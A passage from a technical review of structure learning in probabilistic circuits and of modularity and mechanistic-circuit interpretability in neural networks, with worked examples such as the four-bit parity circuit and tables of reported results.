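| Ad | −19.73 | −57.55 | −48.47 | −19.05 |

Random partitions scored better than LearnSPN on 12 of the 20 datasets. ID-SPN, a refinement of LearnSPN whose input distributions can relate several variables directly, scored better than random partitions on 17 and tied on two, though often by a small margin. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe the performance as comparable, given enough random structures. That summary is fair for most of the datasets, but not for the last four in the table. On DNA, LearnSPN's advantage of 14.7 means it gave a typical test row a probability about 2.4 million times higher than random partitions did.

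The two methods also differ in size, training and how they cluster rows, so the gap may not come from the partitions alone. The third column shows a version of LearnSPN that replaces the full independence tests with a randomised approximation. It does far worse than the original on the same four datasets, but slightly better on Book. The choice of partition therefore probably matters a great deal for a few of these datasets and rather little for many of the others.

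*Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Trapp and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, applied random partitions to images. The procedure ignores which pixels are neighbours, so the authors expect the same performance after any reshuffling of the pixels. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their best circuit classified 98.19% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.32% for an ordinary neural network. Because the partitions were random, everything the circuit learned about digits was in its weights and input distributions, not in which pixels its product nodes separated.

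### Partitions compiled from an expert's model

A partition can also come from prior knowledge. París and colleagues note that experts can build a Bayesian network from causal knowledge, which software can then compile into a circuit. They consider it impossible at present to build a circuit directly from causal knowledge, although people can sometimes draw one by hand to represent a hierarchy of parts and subparts. The first sum-product networks for images, for instance, divided a picture by repeated straight cuts, so neighbouring pixels tended to stay together.

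Suppose a doctor believes that smoking (A) affects lung damage (B), that lung damage affects breathlessness (C), and that smoking has no other effect on breathlessness. The Bayesian network is A → B → C. A compiler can build a circuit whose root sums over the values of B. Each product under the root multiplies an indicator for B by a distribution over A and a distribution over C. This partition encodes the doctor's belief that smoking and breathlessness are independent once the state of the lungs is known. The partition came from the doctor, even if the probabilities were estimated from data, and the circuit is decomposable whether or not the doctor is right.

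Even here, the partition isn't fully determined. A compiler can instead sum over A first and then over B, in which case the top products separate {A} from {B, C}. This second circuit still encodes the doctor's belief by using the same distributions over C given B for both values of A, but its partitions alone don't show it.

### Searching over whole structures

Trapp and colleagues, among others, have tried to give structure learning an explicit objective. They separate the graph of sums and products from the scope function, which assigns a set of variables to each node. They fix the graph and infer a probability distribution over scope functions from the data. Each input node keeps parameters for every variable, including those outside its current scope, so the method can move a variable elsewhere without rebuilding the circuit. The method assigns probabilities to a range of plausible partitions,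 which describes the evidence better than the single structure that LearnSPN returns.

In *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits*, Yang, Gala and Peharz (2023) score a structure by the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all possible parameters. A needlessly complicated structure scores poorly because many of its parameter settings fit badly. They can compute this average exactly for deterministic circuits, in which at most one input of each sum node is non-zero for any complete row. Their learner is still greedy, but it needs almost no tuning and no separate data to choose a threshold.

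*SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026), the most recent proposal, trains a neural network to write circuits one symbol at a time. A grammar blocks any symbol that would violate decomposability or smoothness. The network first learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for circuits that fit the data. On NLTCS, a survey dataset with 16 binary variables, the score rose from −6.229 after imitation to −6.105 after reinforcement learning, slightly below the −6.093 that Ju obtained with LearnSPN. On Plants, which has 69 variables, the network had reached −15.77 with training unfinished, compared with about −12.98 for LearnSPN.

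Ju also sampled ten circuits from the trained network and attributed 85.1% of the variance in their predictions to differences in structure. This is weak evidence that the data leave the partition largely undetermined. The training settings made the network spread its choices far more widely than Bayes' rule would. Ju also treats only the number of inputs to each sum node as a real decision and regards the product symbols as forced, so the variation may have little to do with which variables are grouped together. The paper defines structural variance as a variance of probabilities, but the reported value of 0.324 is higher than ten numbers between 0 and 1 can have. NLTCS is a poor dataset for showing that partitions matter, since random partitions did better than LearnSPN there.

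### Four bits with an even number of ones

For some distributions, several partitions are exactly equivalent, so neither more data nor a better search could identify the right one. An example is the uniform distribution over four-bit strings with an even number of ones. There are eight such strings, each with probability 1/8.

One circuit separates bits 1 and 2 from bits 3 and 4. If the first pair contains an even number of ones, the second pair must too, and if the first is odd, so is the second. Let E₁₂ be the distribution that gives 00 and 11 probability 1/2 each, and let O₁₂ do the same for 01 and 10. With E₃₄ and O₃₄ defined in the same way, the circuit is

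½ E₁₂ E₃₄ + ½ O₁₂ O₃₄.

For 0000 it gives ½ × ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 × 0 = 1/8. For 0001 the first pair is even and the second is odd, so both products are zero. The other 14 strings can be checked the same way.

Nothing in this argument depends on which bits come first. The circuits ½ E₁₃ E₂₄ + ½ O₁₃ O₂₄ and ½ E₁₄ E₂₃ + ½ O₁₄ O₂₃ have the same number of nodes and weights, and they compute the same probability for every string. They differ only in how they sort the strings into the two components:

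| String | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | {1, 4} and {2, 3} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | even | even | even |
| 0011 | even | odd | odd |
| 0101 | odd | even | odd |
| 0110 | odd | odd | even |
| 1001 | odd | odd | even |
| 1010 | odd | even | odd |
| 1100 | even | odd | odd |
| 1111 | even | even | even |

Any three of the four bits are mutually independent, so bits 1 and 2 are no more related than any other pair. Yet a person who had only the first circuit might conclude that bits 1 and 2 belong together and that the data contain an "even" and an "odd" type of case. The other two circuits support incompatible conclusions equally well. The distribution is symmetric in the four bits, so it can't favour one grouping. If all eight strings occur equally often in the data, a Bayesian method whose prior is also symmetric in the bits must give the three partitions equal probability.

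The number of components is more informative than the choice of partition, which is arbitrary. The minimum is two products for all seven ways of dividing the four bits in two, including those that separate one bit from the other three, so it is a property of the distribution. A single product is not enough because it would make the parities of the two sides independent, and they always match.

LearnSPN does badly on this example because it tests for independence before it clusters the rows. Given the eight strings in equal proportions, its pairwise tests find no dependence, so it separates all four bits at once and gives each of the 16 possible strings probability 1/16. Half of the total probability goes to strings that never occur. An algorithm that clustered the rows first, by bit 1 and then by bit 2, would find that bits 3 and 4 always agree in some clusters and always differ in the others,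 and it could recover the distribution exactly.

### Rewriting a circuit for another variable tree

The parity example is unusually symmetric, but one can rewrite any structured circuit for a different variable tree without changing its distribution. Zhang, Arenas and colleagues (2025) give a general method in *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*. At each branching point of the old tree, they attach a hidden variable whose value records which product node is in use there. These hidden variables and the observed ones form a tree-shaped Bayesian network. For each set of variables in the new tree, the method finds hidden variables that block every path between that set and the rest. Given the values of these hidden variables, the set is independent of the rest, so a product can separate the two. Summing over those values then restores the dependence.

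For parity, suppose the circuit for {1, 2} and {3, 4} has a product node for each combination of values on either side. Then one hidden variable, U, records bits 1 and 2, and another, V, records bits 3 and 4. Separating {1, 3} from {2, 4} requires both U and V, because U connects bit 1 to bit 2 and V connects bit 3 to bit 4. Eight of the 16 combinations of U and V have non-zero probability, so the new circuit has eight products at the top, one for each even string. Four of these strings (0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111) are all the ways to combine 00 or 11 on bits 1 and 3 with 00 or 11 on bits 2 and 4, so their products merge into E₁₃ E₂₄. The other four products merge into O₁₃ O₂₄, which gives the second of the three circuits above.

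The size of the rewritten circuit depends on how many hidden variables the method must handle at once. With n observed variables and at most h product nodes at each branching point, the original circuit has size of order nh². The rewritten circuit has size of at most order nhᵏ, where k is the largest number of hidden variables involved at any point of the new tree. In the worst case, k grows with n and the bound becomes exponential.

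Some changes of tree need few extra resources. Zhang and colleagues show that any structured circuit can be converted to a balanced tree with k no greater than 3. A chain of 1,000 variables, which has about 1,000 levels, would then need only about 17, because each split leaves at most two thirds of the variables on one side. This can speed up computation, since a chip must process the levels one after another. One can also rewrite a circuit to follow the same tree as a second circuit, which makes the two easy to multiply. In both cases the new partition is chosen to make computation easier and adds no information about the variables.

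In the earlier example of the copied coins, a badly chosen tree requires exponentially more products than a well-chosen one, no matter how one builds the circuit.

### When a partition carries information

A partition can be informative because equivalent circuits can differ in size. To see this in the parity example, we can keep the partition into {1, 2} and {3, 4} but give the even component a weight of 0.6 and the odd component 0.4. The strings 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111 now have probability 0.15 each, and the other four even strings have 0.10 each. Bits 1 and 2 agree in 60% of cases, as do bits 3 and 4, while the bits in every other pair remain independent.

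The original partition still needs two products at the top, but {1, 3} and {2, 4} now needs four. If the rows of a table are the values of bits 1 and 3 and the columns are the values of bits 2 and 4, none of the four rows is a linear combination of the others. A sum of two products can produce only a table whose rows are all linear combinations of the same two rows. The partition into {1, 4} and {2, 3} also needs four products. The original partition now reflects a real asymmetry between the variables, which anyone can check by comparing the sizes of the circuits.

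If the observed frequencies matched the probabilities exactly, G for bits 1 and 2 would grow by about 0.04 per row, so detecting the asymmetry at the 5% cut-off would take about 95 rows. LearnSPN would then choose the right partition by linking bits 1 and 2 and linking bits 3 and 4. But it would also wrongly treat the two pairs as independent and stop with a single product at the top. That circuit gives the impossible string 0001 a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Recovering the same partition from fresh samples would not expose this error.

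How much we can trust a partition therefore depends on where it is in the circuit. If there is no sum node above the product, we can test the independence directly on new data. If the sum nodes above it correspond to observed variables, as in the doctor's circuit, we can select the matching rows and test the independence there, as long as enough rows remain. If a sum node above it represents a hidden choice, we can't select rows this way. The partition is then evidence about the variables only if circuits with other partitions fit worse or need more components, and we have to build those circuits to find out. A partition chosen at random or for speed could pass this check by luck, but its presence in the circuit alone is not evidence about the variables.

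## Modules in trained neural networks

Unlike a probabilistic circuit, an ordinary neural network has no partition to inspect, so a researcher looking for modules must first decide whether to divide the neurons, the weights or the space of activations. The same network can look thoroughly mixed when divided one way and cleanly separated when divided another.

### Clusters in the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used only the weights. They turned a trained network into a graph with a node for each neuron, where the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. They then looked for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. To score a division into groups X₁ to X_k, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

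n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

W(X₁, rest) is the total strength of the connections between group X₁ and all other neurons. The volume, vol(X₁), is the total connection strength of each neuron, summed over the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice. Each term of the n-cut is the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, and dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share.

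Suppose inputs 1 and 2 feed hidden neurons 3 and 4. The weight from 1 to 3 is 5, the weight from 2 to 4 is −5, and the other two weights are 1. The groups {1, 3} and {2, 4} each have a volume of 12, 2 of which comes from weights to the other group, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 1/3. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} have a worse n-cut of 10/12 + 10/12 = 5/3. No known efficient method always finds the best division of a large network, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups.

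Any mixture of strong and weak weights produces some clustering by chance. In the example, randomly shuffling the four weights gives an equally good division one time in three. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. If a network is more clusterable than its shuffled copies, the difference is due to the arrangement of its weights.

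They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers on handwritten digits and pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. With the neurons divided into ten groups, the average n-cut was 7.14, compared with 7.40 for the shuffled networks. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, widened the gap to 6.69 against 7.42. All 20 of these networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the effect is small, and the groups are still too connected to study in isolation. On average, 71% of a group's connection strength leads out of it without dropout and 67% with dropout, compared with 74% in the shuffled networks.

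Results were mixed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Pruning did not make small ones more clusterable relative to their shuffles, and a mid-sized one was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffles.

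The clustering seems related to what a network learns. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, included networks trained on random images with random labels. Pruning made these networks more clusterable, but no more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of side-by-side digits. Networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles when the task was to add the digits, which favors processing each half separately, than when both halves showed the same digit. But their n-cuts were not lower in absolute terms.

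### Removing a cluster

A cluster of connected neurons need not serve any one function. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters do in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They ablated each cluster's neurons one layer at a time, measured the drop in accuracy, and compared it with the drops from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

They summarised the comparison in two ways. The first score is high when unusually many clusters rank near the top of their comparison groups, and averages 0.98 by chance. The second describes the typical cluster. If ablating a cluster costs x in accuracy and ablating a random group costs μ on average, it is the mean of 2x/(x + μ), which equals 1 when the two do equal damage. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

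| Network and data | Unusually important clusters (chance: 0.98) | Typical importance (equal to random: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The first column is above chance for all five networks, but in three of them the typical cluster matters less than a random group. A value of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage. The method finds some important groups of neurons and many that hardly matter.

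Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster respond to related features of the input. They used optimisation to construct an image that excites a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible. In most networks this worked better for real clusters than for random groups, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster do respond to related features. The clusters rarely specialised in particular classes of image, though. Ablating a cluster usually harmed performance more evenly across the classes than ablating a random group did. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which groups to investigate, but note that it cannot identify what a group does.

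### Masks that isolate the weights for a task

One can also start from a function and look for the weights that carry it out. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and gave each weight an initial 0.9 probability of being kept. They adjusted these probabilities so that the network still performed a chosen subtask with as few weights as possible, then kept every weight with a probability above one half and set the others to zero. Each weight is either kept whole or removed because a mask with intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a new function.

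Csordás and colleagues first tested whether different functions use different weights. They trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with an extra input to select the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition needed 100 weights and multiplication needed those plus 280 others, the shared weights would be only 26% of all the weights in use. They therefore also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100% in this example. They conclude that there is some bias towards separating the functions.

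The second test was whether a network reuses weights when it has to do the same thing twice. Here it received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, again keeping two digits. One adder would be enough if the network could send each pair through it in turn. The feedforward network, which has no memory, received one pair at a time so that the two sums could not interfere. These are its accuracies, along with those of an LSTM, a recurrent network that can schedule its computation over several steps:

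| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. Both networks had learned addition twice, with largely separate weights. The two adders are good modules in that disabling either has little effect on the other. But anyone who had worked out how the first works would have to start again on the second. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because an ordinary network has to use the same weights to route data and to transform it.

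The feedforward network still got a + b right 20% of the time without the weights in its mask. A mask contains enough weights to perform a task, but weights outside it may also contribute. Csordás and colleagues point out that testing the remaining weights is informative only when the two functions share no weights.

The same lack of reuse appeared in a language task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on all types of command, so the weights could handle every combination. They then trained masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations. If the networks had relied on a general rule for "twice", the masks should have preserved it, because commands with other verbs still required it. The networks apparently used some weights only for particular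 combinations.

Image classifiers also had weights devoted to single classes. When the weights needed only for aeroplanes were removed, a network mistook many aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) builds masks by zeroing each of a network's 194,700 weights individually and measuring the effect. It then applies the masks for all layers at once and tests the remaining network. The joint test is necessary because zeroing either of two redundant weights may change nothing, while zeroing both ruins performance on the task.

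### What to put in place of an ablated neuron

Setting a neuron to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so accuracy may drop even if the neuron has little to do with the task. Mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation, has the same problem to some extent. Counterfactual ablation instead substitutes the neuron's activation on a different input.

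*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all three ablation methods on the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In every domain it tests, ablating the neurons associated with that domain lowers accuracy more than ablating neurons associated with other domains. This holds for all three methods, though the size of the drop depends on the method. Counterfactual ablation lowers accuracy the most, because the substituted activation pushes the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information.

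### Superposition and rotated modules

Groups of neurons can be modules only if different functions use different neurons. But functions often share neurons, and one reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring them along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are both present, the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each looks half as strong as it should. This works well if features rarely occur together. Setting the first neuron to zero erases the first feature and also weakens the other two by a quarter, so neither neuron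 is a module for any one feature. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover such features as separate units.

Neurons can also respond to everything when a network has enough dimensions to represent each variable separately. Suppose a network tracks two numbers, p and q, and its two neurons hold p + q and p − q. Disabling either neuron damages both numbers, but p and q lie along perpendicular directions, so rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees separates them completely. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often mistaken such arrangements for a lack of modules.

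They look for a matrix Q that converts the activations h into new coordinates z = Qh. These coordinates form three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and convert back with the inverse of Q. They allow progressively more freedom in choosing Q:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of whole neurons.
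- An orthogonal map rotates the space, preserving lengths and angles. It separates p and q in the example above.
- An invertible map can also stretch and skew the space. A limit on its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, keeps the distortion in check.

A rotation may not be enough. Suppose one neuron holds a + b, another holds b, and later layers recover a by subtraction. Setting the second neuron to zero removes b but also changes the recovered value of a to a + b. Each number can be removed without affecting the other in the skewed coordinates a = (first neuron) − (second neuron) and b = (second neuron), but not in any perpendicular coordinates.

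### Double dissociation in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists look for double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability but spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because the impaired task may be harder. To score double dissociation, Saha and colleagues ablate each of the two subspaces in turn, take the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy, subtract the larger of the two unintended drops, and replace any negative result with zero.

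One of their experiments trained recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. Average accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended drop is 0.314 and the larger unintended drop is 0.036, so these averages give a score of about 0.28. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and the highest score one could normally expect is about 0.37.

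The main experiment used networks with 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues chose two that should have little in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report the stronger of two stimuli. They compared networks using tanh, which squeezes each activation into the range from −1 to 1, with networks using softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive. Earlier work had found specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. These are the double-dissociation scores:

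| Network | Single neurons | Orthogonal map | Invertible map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

For the single-neuron scores, Saha and colleagues assigned neurons to tasks by how much their activity varied during each. In tanh networks, ablating these groups did at least as much unintended as intended damage, which gives a score of zero. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. A rotation raised it to 0.37, so the tanh networks separated the two tasks considerably, but not by neuron. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a fifth of a half-turn of the target, so random answers would be right about one time in five. If an ablated network answers at random, the highest possible score is therefore a little under 0.8, which the softplus networks come close to but the tanh networks do not.

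The invertible map's lower score in the softplus networks must come from imperfect training of the map. Every rotation is also an invertible map, so the best invertible map can't be worse than the best rotation. The invertible scores are also the best that Saha and colleagues found across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried, so a typical setting may score lower.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

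Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models, they measured correlations and how well each subspace retrieved similar items, and in their discussion they describe an ablation test as a natural next step. The experiments therefore do not show that content and style in vision models, or syntax and meaning in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation", as the abstract says.

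The vision experiment combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles, so each picture shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. It then compared each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the content and style subspaces. With an invertible map on the Swin-Base model, pictures of the same style were 16.1 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace. Pictures of the same content were 5.3 times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With a permutation, the ratios were only 1.10 and 1.02, so assigning whole neurons to subspaces barely separated content from style. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family did not separate content and style well under any of the maps.

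The same pattern appears in Pythia 410M, a small language model, where invertible and orthogonal maps separated sentences with the same grammar from sentences with the same meaning much better than permutations did. Part of the success with meaning may come from paraphrases that share words with the original.

One of the paper's own results is a reason not to treat successful retrieval as evidence of a module. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal fairly well (R² of 0.77), and another did almost as well for colour. Ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The content and style subspaces could likewise contain information without being necessary for the network's performance.

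### What a trained map proves

Saha and colleagues name two functions in advance and train each map to find them. In the recurrent networks, they train Q together with two simple readouts, one that must perform task A from the first block and one that must perform task B from the second. With enough freedom, such a procedure might separate any two functions, even if the network itself does not keep them separate.

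Their controls make this unlikely. The same method failed on pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, where the highest score was 0.052. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling the content and style labels in the vision experiment also removed nearly all the separation. Training the readouts doesn't directly reward a selective effect of ablation either, although Saha and colleagues used an estimate of that effect to choose among saved versions of each map.

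The double dissociations are therefore good evidence that the recurrent networks contain separable subspaces for the chosen pairs of tasks, but not that those subspaces are the networks' only or most natural modules. Suppose the network in the earlier example, whose neurons hold a + b and b, has three tasks, which are to output a, b and a + b. A researcher could get a clean double dissociation from the same activations by testing either a and b or b and a + b. With the first pair, the researcher would find two skewed directions and conclude that neither neuron is a module for one task. With the second, the researcher would find that each neuron is a perfect module.

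In the motion and colour networks, ablating the residual also reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the two named subspaces leave out something that both tasks need. Even a perfect double dissociation shows only where to intervene to disable a function, not how the network computes it.

### Training networks to be modular

If modules are hard to find after training, researchers can encourage them during training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty based on the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the weight graph. If a network consists of k disconnected groups, the k smallest eigenvalues are zero, and weak connections between the groups raise them only slightly. In the earlier four-neuron example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 1/3 but would be zero without the two weak connections. Penalising the second-, third- and fourth-smallest eigenvalues therefore pushes the network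 towards four groups.

They tested the penalty on small fully connected networks that classified digits, ten for each condition:

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks better than all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
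| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The table only partly supports Filan and colleagues' report that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the networks were less clusterable on average than shuffled versions of themselves. The penalty had changed the mix of strong and weak weights without arranging them into unusually good groups. With pruning, the arrangement improved, but the error rate rose by more than half, from 6.6% to 10.4%.

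A method that needs less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, multiplied the weights within groups by 4.6 and those between groups by 0.6, and then trained as usual. This made fully connected networks more clusterable with no loss of test accuracy, but had much less effect on convolutional networks.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* that the clusters in already trained models are highly enmeshed. This is compatible with Filan and colleagues' results, since a network can be more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself even if most of its connection strength is between groups. Golechha and colleagues therefore trained networks with a "clusterability loss" that discourages interaction between clusters. Using automated interpretability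 methods, they report that the resulting clusters learn different, disjoint and smaller mechanistic circuits. This is more useful than a lower n-cut because a person has less to work through in a smaller mechanistic circuit.

Other training methods encourage groups of neurons to form without specifying the groups. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) observe in *Seeing is Believing* that reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither an ordinary network's training loss nor its usual penalties, so nothing encourages related neurons to be near each other. Their method penalises long connections, as wiring costs might in a brain. It produced visibly modular networks for many simple tasks, including computing formulas. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to make decisions from rewards, and adds methods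 for extracting the modules and working out what they do.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trains networks with noise that grows with the signal, or with an equivalent penalty. On problems made up of separate parts, training produced modular solutions without explicit pruning. With limited training data, these networks also generalised far better to unfamiliar inputs than fully connected networks, so modularity can improve performance when it matches the problem.

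*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides the neurons of selected layers into fixed blocks, without constraining the weights. It trains the network to activate only one block per layer for each input, while spreading the inputs across the blocks. The block boundaries are therefore known before training, as in a probabilistic circuit with a fixed partition. But the designer does not assign the blocks any meaning, so someone still has to find out which inputs each block handles and what those inputs have in common.

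## Finding circuits in neural networks and training for them

Mechanistic circuits are subgraphs of a network that are meant to go further than modules by explaining how the network arrives at its answer. Researchers first looked for them in ordinary trained networks. More recently, some have trained networks in which circuits should be easier to find.

### From a task to a mechanistic circuit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is called the residual stream, and its entries are called channels. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers consist of neurons that process each token separately. After the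 last layer, the network turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes reverse-engineering as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and revise it if the test fails.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known early example. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They treated the network's 144 attention heads as the units of analysis and measured how much higher it scored "Mary" than "John". They then replaced the outputs of heads, observed how this difference changed, and identified 26 heads that carry out roughly three steps: find the name that occurs twice,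 suppress it, and copy the remaining name to the end.

Trying every part separately takes many runs of the network, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient instead. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula for counterfactual ablation. If f is a part's activation on the original input, f′ its activation on the input that supplies the replacement and M the measure of performance, the estimated change is

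ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f) · (f′ − f).

This is exact only if M changes linearly with f. If M were f², raising f from 1 to 3 would change M by 8, but the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4. A ranking based on such estimates still needs an actual intervention to confirm it.

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the result:

- A mechanistic circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full network when everything outside it is ablated.
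- It is complete if it leaves out nothing the network uses. To check this, one removes the same parts from the mechanistic circuit and from the full network and sees whether their performance still matches.
- It is minimal if every part matters, at least once certain other parts are gone.

Suppose either of two heads is enough to give the right answer a lead of 4 points, and using both adds nothing. The first head alone is a faithful and minimal mechanistic circuit. It isn't complete, because removing the head cuts the lead to 0 in the circuit but leaves it at 4 in the full network.

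Real networks have backups like this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove the ablated part was unimportant. A large drop shows the part matters, but several accounts of what it does may predict the same drop.

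### Sparse autoencoders and graphs of features

Because of superposition, heads and neurons can be awkward units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Cirillo and colleagues give the standard equations:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the original activation, h the list of features and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

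In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a sparse autoencoder could use the three directions as its weights, with no offsets. It would reconstruct a single feature exactly. But when the first two features are both present, x is about (0.5, 0.87) and the reconstruction is about (0.25, 0.43), which is half of x. An analysis based on these features would miss the other half unless it included the error as a separate, unexplained node.

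A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder, its successor, uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on a particular prompt and whose edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a feature for Michael Jordan and a feature for sport combine into a feature for a discussion of basketball.

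Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that attribution graphs have produced mechanistic circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but do not fully explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do. The general connections between features are also noisy, so researchers have to redo the analysis for each prompt. Later work explains some of the attention, but the explanation usually involves many heads. Gao and colleagues also object that an attribution graph may reflect the replacement layers as well as the network's own mechanism. They were proposing a rival method, but the objection applies to any analysis that replaces part of a network with an approximation.

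The extra features may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace mechanistic circuits directly through the neurons.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network itself instead of adding a second one to interpret it. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up these scarce connections.

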